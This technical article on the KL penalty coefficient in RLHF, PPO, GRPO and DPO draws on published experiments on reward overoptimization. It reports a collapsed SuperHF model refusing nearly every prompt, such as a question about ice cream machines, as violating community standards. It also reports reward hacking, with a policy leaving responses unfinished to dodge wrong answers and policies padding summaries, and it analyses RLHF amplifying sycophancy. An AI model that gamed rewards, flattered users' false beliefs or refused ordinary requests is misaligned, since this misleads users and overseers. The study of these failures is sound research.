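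The design also favoured a coefficient of 0.2, because Mukobi and colleagues took every other setting from their best PPO run, which had used that value. A learning rate that works at 0.2 may be too high at 0.05, so the table probably makes small coefficients look worse than they have to be. Other restraints can restore some of the stability lost with a small coefficient. In the InstructGPT project, adding pretraining text to PPO made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without that text, training diverged at every learning rate above about 0.000008.

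SuperHF, the alternative method in the same paper, failed differently. It samples 16 responses to a prompt, fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward and repeats. Its KL penalty uses the divergence in the opposite direction from PPO's, so the two methods' coefficients are not comparable. Without the penalty, SuperHF reached its highest reward, but its responses became nearly identical. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, one model trained this way replied that the question violated community standards. It gave almost the same reply to nearly every prompt from a set designed to provoke harmful answers. With a coefficient of 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the responses stayed about as varied as the original model's.

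Without a KL penalty, an unstable optimizer may never reach high rewards, while a stable one may reach them and exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ranking coefficients by reward alone would therefore put β = 0 last for PPO and first for SuperHF. Detecting the exploitation requires a separate measure, such as human ratings or the variety of the responses.

The effect of the coefficient also depends on the starting model. Mukobi and colleagues swept SuperHF's coefficient from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds, starting once from plain LLaMA and once from a version they had fine-tuned on instructions. The instruction-tuned model gave both high reward and varied responses over a wider range of coefficients, plausibly because it needs to change less to produce a good answer.

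### Better reward models tolerate smaller coefficients

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters by using each to train Tülu 2 13B, an openly released chat model, with PPO. Both reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's judgements. In pilot experiments, the team tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05.

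Ivison and colleagues found that with a 13B reward model, average performance on 11 benchmarks dropped considerably as β shrank. Results with a 70B reward model were more robust and were best at a smaller coefficient. They settled on 0.05 for the 13B model and 0.0325 for the 70B one, which gave averages of 62.2 and 62.8, compared with 56.8 before PPO. Once each model had a suitable coefficient, using the 70B model instead of the 13B one raised the average by only 0.6 points, although it raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5 points.

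The best coefficient also depended on the benchmark. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with another model's, were highest at the lowest β, but GSM8K accuracy fell significantly. Ivison and colleagues point out that the reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences, so following them more closely led GPT-4 to rate the responses higher. Someone choosing a coefficient on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have made the model worse at math without noticing.

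A simple model shows why both reward quality and the choice of benchmark can change the best coefficient. Suppose the learned score is r = g + e, where g is the gold reward and e is an error. Under the reference model, let g and e be independent and normally distributed, with variances s_g² and s_e². The optimal policy then raises the average gold reward by s_g²/β, at a KL of (s_g² + s_e²)/(2β²). Suppose also that each nat costs c points in qualities that the reward does not measure, such as skill at mathematics. The net gain is

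$$\frac{s_g^2}{\beta} - c\,\frac{s_g^2+s_e^2}{2\beta^2},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best coefficient:

$$\beta_{\rm best} = c\left(1+\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\right).$$

With a perfect reward model, the best coefficient is c. If the reward model's errors have the same variance as the gold reward, the best coefficient is 2c, because half of the variation in the reward used for training is error. Reducing the error variance from 1 to 0.3 times the gold variance would lower the best coefficient by 35 percent, for example from 0.05 to 0.0325. The value of c depends on what the developer wants. It is close to zero for someone who cares only about GPT-4's evaluation, and larger for someone who also wants correct arithmetic.

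However, a reward model's scores can account for its errors by being less extreme where its predictions are less reliable. If the scores shrink by exactly the right amount, the best coefficient in the model above is c regardless of accuracy. Bradley–Terry training encourages this shrinkage on text like the training data. The reward models in the *SuperHF* experiments, for instance, picked the preferred response only 67 percent of the time, but their predicted probabilities matched how often they were right. On unfamiliar text, nothing ensures that the scores shrink enough. A better reward model probably permits a smaller coefficient mainly because it makes fewer confident mistakes on such text.

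Reward scale may also explain part of the difference between 0.05 and 0.0325, because Ivison and colleagues did not normalize the rewards. If the 70B model's scores had a 35 percent smaller spread, the two coefficients would represent the same penalty strength. However, the team reports that PPO was quite robust to differences in reward range, and rescaling the rewards could not by itself raise the best achievable performance.

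### Why the best values do not transfer

The best coefficients in these sweeps range from 0.01 to 0.2, but this does not mean that one project needed a penalty 20 times as strong as another.

| Training runs | Best β | Measure of success | Rewards rescaled? | Additional restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.01–0.02 | human ratings | no, only shifted | pretraining text in the updates |
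| PPO baseline for SuperHF | 0.2 | score from a second reward model | yes | training only small adapter layers |
| Tülu 2, 13B reward model | 0.05 | average of 11 benchmarks | no | one pass over the prompts |
| Tülu 2, 70B reward model | 0.0325 | average of 11 benchmarks | no | one pass over the prompts |

Differences in reward scale alone could produce much of this range. For the SuperHF baseline, it also matters whether the program rescaled the reward before or after subtracting the penalty.

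The measures of success also differ. A second reward model trained on similar data probably shares many of the first one's mistakes, so it is less likely than human raters to penalize overoptimization. If the LLaMA project had used human ratings, the best coefficient might have been higher than 0.2. InstructGPT's updates also included pretraining text, which protected some of the model's abilities and may have reduced the need for the KL penalty.

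All three sweeps report results against the coefficient. Plotting them against achieved KL would remove most of the dependence on reward scale and show whether the coefficients chosen in two projects led to a similar distance from the reference model. Without measurements of achieved KL, the published range can serve as a starting point for a new search, but there is little reason to prefer one published value over another.

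A sensible first sweep spaces the coefficients by factors of two or three. The LLaMA results show that a twofold change can determine whether training works at all, so testing only 0.01, 0.1 and 1 could miss the useful range. If small coefficients fail because training becomes unstable, it is worth trying a lower learning rate before ruling them out.

### Training with no penalty

Results at β = 0 look much better when a program can check the answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mathematics and programming with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which already wrote long chains of reasoning, and increased the maximum response length in stages.

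To test the KL penalty, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001 in the first stage, then continued from the same checkpoint with either β = 0.001 or β = 0. With the penalty, the KL divergence quickly fell towards zero, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) stopped improving significantly. They therefore used no KL penalty for their released models. Average accuracy on two years of AIME and a programming benchmark rose from 43.6 to 57.5 percent for the 7B model, and from 57.8 to 72.8 percent for a 32B model.

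Such a small coefficient pulled the policy back surprisingly strongly, perhaps partly because the training stage had changed. The first stage of their recipe limited responses to 8,000 tokens. When they trained a related model at this limit, about 40 percent of its responses were initially cut off and received no reward, and much of the early improvement came from writing shorter responses. The second stage doubled the limit, so some of what the policy had learned no longer earned extra reward, and even a weak penalty could undo it.

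The reference model was also out of date. It was still the original model, although the first stage had produced a better one. Using the first-stage checkpoint as the new reference would have removed the pull towards the original while keeping some restraint. He et al. compared only the two coefficients, so their experiment does not show whether the penalty is harmful in itself or only when the reference is outdated.

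Even with β set to zero, the loss still clipped large updates, and both runs included an entropy bonus that switched on whenever the policy's entropy fell below a target. An entropy bonus alone was enough here but not in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment. This difference suggests that the kind of reward matters a great deal.

DeepSeek-AI similarly observes in its DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. The report presents this as practical experience and does not include a sweep showing how large the benefit is.

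In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) found that GRPO made far fewer errors with a KL penalty than without one. He trained a small two-layer transformer to transform short sequences of binary tokens, and rewarded it only if the entire output was correct. For sequences of 7 tokens, the error rate was 14.5 percent with the penalty and 66.6 percent without it. For 8 tokens, the rates were 27.6 and 92.5 percent. At 9 and 10 tokens, GRPO without the penalty learned essentially nothing.

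But this penalty measures the distance from the policy that generated the current batch of responses, not from a fixed reference model. In each batch, it takes effect only when training makes further passes over the same responses. Like PPO's clipping, it limits individual updates but not the total drift over a run.

Another of Kaddour's experiments supports this reading. When all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from their rewards, yet removing such groups from the loss raised the error rate from 6.3 to 29.7 percent in a setting with 32 responses per prompt. Kaddour suggests that these groups helped because, in later passes, they pulled the policy back towards the one that had generated the batch.

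The released 7B and 32B Skywork models took only one gradient step per batch, so a penalty of this kind would have had no effect on their training. The two findings are compatible, because GRPO may need something to limit repeated updates on the same data even where it does not need to stay close to the original model. But the size of Kaddour's effect may be specific to his setup. Even with the penalty, GRPO's error rate was 4.3 percent with one pass, 37.6 percent with two, and 1.1 percent with 16.

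### Why checked answers need less protection

A program that compares a final answer with the known solution rarely makes the kind of error that a learned reward model makes on unfamiliar text. It gives a wrong answer a reward of 0, however strange the reasoning before it. The error variance in the formula for the best coefficient is therefore close to zero.

Checked rewards also have a maximum. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, a policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model, has a KL of log(1/p), or 2.3 nats for p = 0.1. Once every response in a group is correct, the rewards are all equal and GRPO gets no gradient from them. A learned reward model almost always scores some responses above others, so training can keep moving the policy toward higher scores long after its responses have stopped improving.

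A moderate penalty should do little harm if training makes only the changes needed for perfect accuracy. At β = 0.1, the penalty for those 2.3 nats is 0.23 points, compared with a gain of 0.9. Real training adds more KL than this, because changing the network to solve one problem also changes how it writes everything else. If the penalty applies to the total KL, these changes add up over long reasoning. At β = 0.1, a drift of 0.01 nats per token subtracts 10 points over 10,000 tokens, while a correct answer adds only 1. This is one reason coefficients for long reasoning tend to be far smaller than those for chat.

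Whether a coefficient is large enough depends on the reward. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO with β = 0.001. When the reward came from checking correctness, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 53.0 to 69.1 percent. Replacing the checker with a score computed from the model's own probabilities, which is high when a response is much more likely with the question than without it, reduced accuracy to 21.0 percent and the average response from 765 tokens to 84. Combining the two rewards gave 71.4 percent. The penalty was adequate as long as the reward included correctness, but far too weak to prevent the model from exploiting the other score when it was the only reward.

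Checked rewards can also be exploited. In runs without a KL penalty, He et al. tried ignoring responses that exceeded the length limit, so that the model would not be punished for unfinished work. Accuracy on finished responses rose, but the share of unfinished ones grew and overall accuracy fell. The team describes this as apparent reward hacking, since the model could in effect avoid a wrong answer by never finishing. They corrected the reward by counting unfinished responses as failures again. A KL penalty might have slowed the exploitation, but it would also have slowed useful learning.

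### What carries over to preference training

The success of β = 0 on mathematics is poor evidence for removing the penalty when the reward comes from a learned preference model. Researchers who tried that got bad results: InstructGPT received low human ratings, PPO on LLaMA-7B earned low reward, and SuperHF produced nearly identical responses. These experiments are from 2022 and 2023, and better reward models may since have made smaller coefficients safe. The comparison by Ivison and colleagues gives some support to this possibility, but the best coefficient for the 70B reward model was still well above zero.

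The problem of an outdated reference model does carry over. Developers who train in several rounds, collecting new preferences each time, can also end up with a penalty that pulls the policy back towards a model they have already improved on. Lowering β weakens that pull but also gives the policy more freedom to exploit the reward model. Resetting the reference model addresses the cause more directly, but lets the policy drift further from the original model overall.

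Individual updates also need to be stable, whatever the source of the reward. If a run with a small coefficient diverges, a lower learning rate or fewer passes over each batch may fix it without a larger coefficient. If the run is stable and its reward rises while people like the responses less, the problem is more likely to be the reward model, and it is reasonable to increase the coefficient.

Many models are now trained on both kinds of reward, so a single coefficient has to suit both mathematics problems with a reliable checker and open-ended requests with a fallible reward model. DeepSeek-AI's observation suggests setting the coefficient separately for each domain, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics and a stronger one for open-ended requests. Training on mathematics can still change how the same network answers other requests, so the training mix needs enough open-ended prompts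 for the stronger penalty to have an effect.

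## How does the coefficient relate to reward overoptimization?

Lowering the KL coefficient lets a policy move further from the reference model, and up to a point its responses get better. Past that point the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward falls. In the most detailed experiments on the question, the coefficient determined how far from the reference model the policy ended up, but did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance.

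### Human preference rises, then falls

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) showed the pattern with human judges. The researchers trained GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts, ran PPO at a range of KL coefficients, and asked annotators to compare each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, annotators liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward model scores went with worse summaries. One policy reached a KL of 250 nats. Summaries were supposed to stay under 48 tokens, so that is more than 5 nats per token, which makes a typical token over 180 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

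The team also found that the reward model undervalued shorter summaries, a mistake that a policy could exploit. Annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and other annotators compared the two versions. When the improved version was shorter, people preferred it 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time. Training against that reward model therefore rewards a policy for padding its summaries.

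Stiennon and colleagues varied the coefficient to produce policies at different KL distances from the starting policy, so one cannot use their curve to separate the effect of the coefficient from the effect of distance.

### How a small coefficient selects a mistake

The exact optimum, which multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), already produces this rise and fall. Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary response 70 percent of the time, a good one 29.9 percent, and one that the reward model scores too highly 0.1 percent. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −3.

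| β | Share of fooling responses | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 14.9% | 1.11 | 0.37 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 98.7% | 1.99 | −2.95 | 6.76 |

As β falls, most of the added probability at first goes to the good response, because it starts out 299 times as common as the bad one. The bad response overtakes it when e^(1/β) reaches 299, at β = 0.175. If the reference model produced the bad response a thousand times less often, this would happen at β = 0.079, which is only a little more than 50% lower.

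*ARMOR* (2026) offers a similar explanation for failures in actual training. Its experiment started at the point where overoptimization was emerging and used the best model so far as the reference. Even at β = 0.1, training became unstable after a brief improvement. The paper argues that a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little increase in KL if the reference model already produces them. A much larger coefficient (1.0) penalized all changes indiscriminately, including useful ones.

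### Why the score grows with the square root of KL

Early in training, the reward model's average score tends to grow in proportion to the square root of the KL. To see why, write a slightly changed policy as π = π_ref·(1 + εh), where h says which responses gain or lose probability and averages zero under the reference model. To leading order,

$$\text{gain in reward} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, r), \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[h^2].$$

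Both averages are taken under the reference model. The KL is at its minimum there, so for small changes it grows with ε². The reward is generally not at a maximum there, because the model has not yet been trained on it, so it grows with ε, and therefore with √KL. The direction that gains the most reward for a given KL is h = r − m, where m is the average reward. Its gain is s·√(2·KL), the same as for the normally distributed rewards discussed earlier. Here the formula holds for any reward distribution with a finite standard deviation s, but only for small changes.

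This argument does not guarantee that the proxy score is linear in √KL at tens of nats. However, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the proxy score curves near the start and becomes roughly linear in √KL at larger distances.

If a run's proxy score follows m·√KL, with m now the slope of that line, its slope per nat is m/(2√KL). A run that trains for long enough settles where another nat is worth exactly β, which gives

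$$\mathrm{KL} = \left(\frac{m}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

As with normally distributed rewards, halving the coefficient quadruples the KL.

### A reward model in place of people

Because measuring a whole curve with human judges is expensive, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and all had first been trained on human demonstrations. The gold scores are in standard deviations from the starting policy's average.

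The experiments compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n requires no further training, and its KL is usually computed as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\rm RL} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

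The constants a and b differ between the two methods. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and checked it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still held. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not expect it to hold near the origin.

To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its derivative to zero:

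$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\rm peak} = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R_{\rm peak} = b\,d_{\rm peak}.$$

The gain returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), where the KL is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. With a = 2 and b = 0.7 (illustrative values, not fitted ones), the gain peaks at 4.5 when d = 6.4, or 41 nats, and falls back to zero at 303 nats.

Every such curve has the same shape when scaled to its peak. When d is c times its value at the peak, the gain is c·(1 − log c) times the maximum.

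| KL relative to the peak | KL in the example (nats) | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 10 | 85% |
| one half | 21 | 95% |
| equal | 41 | 100% |
| twice | 82 | 92% |
| four times | 164 | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 303 | 0% |

Missing the peak by a factor of two in either direction loses little of the gain. Missing it by a factor of four loses 15 percent of the gain if the run stops short and 39 percent if it overshoots, so the larger coefficient is the safer choice when the peak's location is uncertain.

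### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, a stayed almost constant as the proxy grew, while b fell smoothly. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak because b appears in an exponent. In the example, lowering b from 0.7 to 0.6 moves the peak gold reward from 41 to 106 nats and raises it from 4.5 to 6.2. If the proxy score grows by 2 for each unit of d, the coefficient that makes training settle at the peak falls from 0.16 to 0.10. This is another reason why Ivison and colleagues' larger reward model worked best with a smaller coefficient.

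More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL.

The KL at which the true reward peaks does not transfer between methods, because PPO reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or true reward, and PPO seems to make many of them. The two methods looked much more alike when their results were plotted against the proxy score instead of KL.

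The usual best-of-n formula can also be wrong. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs cases where the true KL stops growing as n increases but the formula's value keeps rising. For example, if the best response has a reference probability of one half, always choosing it gives a KL of 0.69 nats, however large n is. A single long free-form response rarely has such a high probability, so the formula is probably adequate for Gao and colleagues' prompts.

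Independent, normally distributed errors, like those assumed earlier in the formula for the best coefficient, would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but would never make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, length may be a reliable sign of quality in the training data but stop being one when answers become longer than any in that data.

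### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, they varied the coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Every run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. A larger coefficient made the run settle at a lower KL on that curve, much like stopping an unpenalized run early.

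The penalty did raise the proxy score at any given KL. A plausible reason is that a penalized policy avoids changes that add KL without raising the proxy score. The gold score did not rise with it, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Anyone watching only the proxy would have thought the penalized runs were better.

If this result holds generally, the coefficient and the number of training steps are partly interchangeable. A developer could train once with a weak penalty, save checkpoints, have people rate them and keep the best one. That would trace the whole curve in a single run, whereas a sweep over coefficients needs one run per point. A penalty still has an advantage, because once a run has settled, training it for too long does not make it drift past the peak.

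Early stopping is equivalent to a KL penalty only if the weakly penalized run is stable. Mukobi and colleagues' weakly penalized PPO runs on LLaMA-7B were not stable, so early stopping could not have replaced the penalty there.

Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth of KL. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but the team could not explain why.

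### Can anything raise the curve?

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but requires more training steps. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' measurements, in which the penalty left the gold score at each KL unchanged and widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The textbook's claim may hold under other settings, but the measured result deserves more weight until someone repeats the sweep with different hyperparameters.

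Later experiments show that other methods can beat the KL penalty at the same distance from the reference model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B against proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with a reward model based on Llama 3 8B as the gold standard. Their method gives the proxy a second output that predicts the next token in the proxy's training data. During reinforcement learning, a token that would not occur in that data gets the lowest possible value, while other tokens carry no penalty, however far the policy has moved from the reference model.

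With this method, the gold reward kept rising at KL values where runs with a KL penalty had already overoptimized, at each of the coefficients Dai and colleagues compared. Another of their measurements suggests that this is because the proxy reward model is less accurate outside its training data. When they compared responses generated during training with the initial model's responses, the proxy and gold models ranked the same response higher in 75.9 percent of cases if every token was of a kind found in the proxy's training data, and in 58.1 percent if some were not. KL measures distance from the reference model, which is only a rough guide to distance from the reward model's data, so the reward model can still be accurate at a high KL or already unreliable at a low one.

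Besides the reference resets described earlier, another way to raise the curve is to collect new preferences as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies if training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model:

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

The gain from the extra rounds is b·d·log k, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d, not the KLs, add up. Two rounds would add 3.1 to the example's peak gain of 4.5, which seems implausibly large, and the prediction was untested at publication. It is plausible that extra rounds help, since each new reward model learns from responses like those the policy now writes.

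### When no coefficient is large enough

Suppose a response has a small probability p under the reference policy and a proxy reward higher than the others by g. The optimal policy gives this response most of the probability once the coefficient β falls below about g/log(1/p). A coefficient can therefore suppress every error only if large errors are rare enough. This holds for normally distributed rewards, where the probability of a reward above t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The threshold is then about 2/t, so a smaller β is enough to suppress more extreme errors.

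In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). The threshold then grows without limit, so for every β, some mistake adds more reward than the KL penalty subtracts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves more generally that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

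Suppose that the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and that a policy copies the reference model except that it draws one response in 100,000 from those with reward above a million. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. The reference model produces such responses with probability 10⁻¹⁸, yet the KL is only about 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normal with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a KL of 50 nats. The other 99,999 responses are no better than before, so the typical user sees no difference despite the large increase in average proxy reward.

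Light tails give the opposite result, provided that the error is independent of the gold reward. The factor e^(r/β) then splits into one factor for the gold reward and one for the error, so the optimal policy has the same gold reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. The error only adds KL divergence, and lowering the coefficient keeps improving the policy.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* then checks which case applies to two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normal, but its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. A search for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly found some, but they were so improbable that using the best one for 1 percent of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less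 than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out worse cases.

The paper attributes the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues saw to errors that depend on response quality, which can cause overoptimization even if reward models have light tails. The example with three responses shows how this can happen, since the reward model overrates the worst response most. That example involves no heavy tail, and a large enough coefficient prevents the damage.

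Heavy tails could still appear with other rewards, such as the profit of a trading system. Capping the reward removes the problem in theory, because no single response can then earn enough reward to offset an arbitrarily large KL penalty. But capping may create another problem, because a trading system could then receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose changing the penalty instead. They use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as order 1. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average ratio π/π_ref, whereas KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm. Very large ratios therefore count for much more than they do in KL. For the policy that writes one extreme response in 100,000, the order-2 divergence is about 18 nats,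 while the KL is about 0.0003. They prove that limiting this divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

They had to create heavy-tailed rewards for their experiment, since ordinary reward models seem not to have them. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO at β = 1 and raised the proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs. This changes no rankings, so a benchmark that tests only which response a reward model prefers could not detect it. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while Rényi penalties of higher order gave a steadier relation between proxy and gold rewards. The benefit may come partly from a stronger penalty, because the Rényi divergence of a given policy grows with the order even when the coefficient is fixed. A comparison with larger KL coefficients would show how much of the gain comes from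 using a different divergence.

### When the coefficient changes the direction of an effect

In these experiments, lowering the coefficient helps at first and then harms. It can also change whether training increases or decreases a particular behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a large β means a weak penalty. The discussion below uses the KL coefficient instead.

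Divide the responses to a prompt into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. At the optimum, agreement becomes more common than in the reference model exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agrees}\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{corrects}\big],$$

with both averages taken under the reference model. At a large coefficient, this amounts to asking which group has the higher average reward. At a small one, the few highest-scoring responses dominate the averages.

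The paper constructs a case where the two differ. To add numbers to it, suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 90 percent of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10 percent, which are very well written, have a reward of 3. Corrections then average only 0.3. If the reference model agrees half the time, the optimal policy agrees 55 percent of the time at β = 2 and 15 percent of the time at β = 0.5. The optimal policy agrees more often than the reference model only when β is above 1.07.

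Swapping the two groups gives a more worrying case, in which corrections score better on average but a few flattering responses score best of all. Training at β = 2 would then reduce agreement to 45 percent, while training at β = 0.5 would raise it to 85 percent. Someone who measured sycophancy only at β = 2 would expect a smaller coefficient to reduce it further.

The reversal is a theoretical possibility, as the paper's experiments do not vary the coefficient. The experiments do show that reward models often score agreement above correction. For each of many prompts containing a false belief, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and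 less common on the others.

Human ratings may not reveal this kind of failure. If annotators prefer to see the user's belief confirmed, their approval can rise along with sycophancy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work, since a gold reward model measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people really want. Detecting the second gap requires a separate test, such as questions with known answers.

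Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for responses that agree with a user who is wrong. The smallest amount that stops agreement from rising is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages above, or zero if that is negative. In the first example, no correction is needed at β = 0.5. The correction is 0.40 at β = 2 and approaches 0.7, the difference between the average rewards, as β grows. A correction tuned at one coefficient may therefore be too large or too small at another. The method also requires a detector that reliably recognizes agreement, even when the policy learns to agree in less obvious ways.

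## Does beta in DPO set the distance from the reference model?

In DPO, β sets the distance from the reference model only loosely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reading, that the KL term keeps the policy within a specified distance of the reference model. On this reading, a smaller β should let the policy move further. But the DPO loss has no KL term, and its β only multiplies the preference margin Δ. As a result, β also changes the size of the training steps, and the loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, both of which weaken the link between β and distance.

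### A smaller β also means smaller steps

Each pair pushes the margin Δ up with weight β·σ(−βΔ), which is the size of the DPO loss's gradient with respect to Δ. The β in front comes from the chain rule. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each parameter by the learning rate times the gradient, so every step has the product of the learning rate and β as a factor. Dividing β by ten at a fixed learning rate makes the first steps ten times smaller.

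Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out what this does to the distance a run covers. He assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient above is no larger than some threshold τ, which stands for noise, learning-rate decay and the limited length of the run. Setting β·σ(−βΔ) = τ gives e^(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, and so the margin at which training stalls:

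$$\Delta_{\rm stall} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right).$$

The gradient is largest at the start, where it equals β/2. If β is below 2τ, the gradient is under the threshold τ from the first step and the policy doesn't move. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. As β increases above 2τ, the stall margin rises and then falls. With v = β/τ − 1, setting the derivative to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, so v ≈ 3.59 and the margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ. Below this peak, the steps are too weak to move the policy far. Above it, the loss flattens out at a smaller margin.

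For τ = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the peak is near β = 0.00275, with a stall margin of 464 nats.

### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov tested the prediction on Qwen3-4B with HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgements. He used plain SGD at a fixed peak learning rate and trained only small adapter layers. The table compares the formula with his measurements on held-out pairs.

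| β | Stall margin, τ = 0.0006 (nats) | Measured average margin (nats) | Measured KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | dead zone | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | dead zone | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |

Cutting β fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.002, raised the KL by only about 50%, from 0.54 to 0.83, but this still fits the usual reading that a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model. Below 0.002, that reading fails. Halving β to 0.001 cut the KL by more than half, and the run at β = 0.0005 ended closer to the reference model than the run at β = 0.075, even though the second β is 150 times as large.

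The formula predicts the shape of the margin curve but not its height. Measured margins are about a third of the predicted ones. This is unsurprising because the formula gives the maximum margin for a single pair, while the measurement is an average over pairs that mostly stay below that maximum. The match in the peak's location is weak evidence for the formula, since Kruzhilov estimated τ from that location. Fitting the whole curve gave a similar value, 0.00064, but used data from the same sweep.

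"Dead zone" is also too strong a name, because the policy still trained there, though slowly. At β = 0.001, which is inside the zone, it moved by 0.35 nats per token, or 70 nats over a 200-token response.

The β at the peak is not a safe value to copy into another project. In Kruzhilov's model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate should halve both the dead zone and the β at the peak.

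### Why loss values cannot be compared across β

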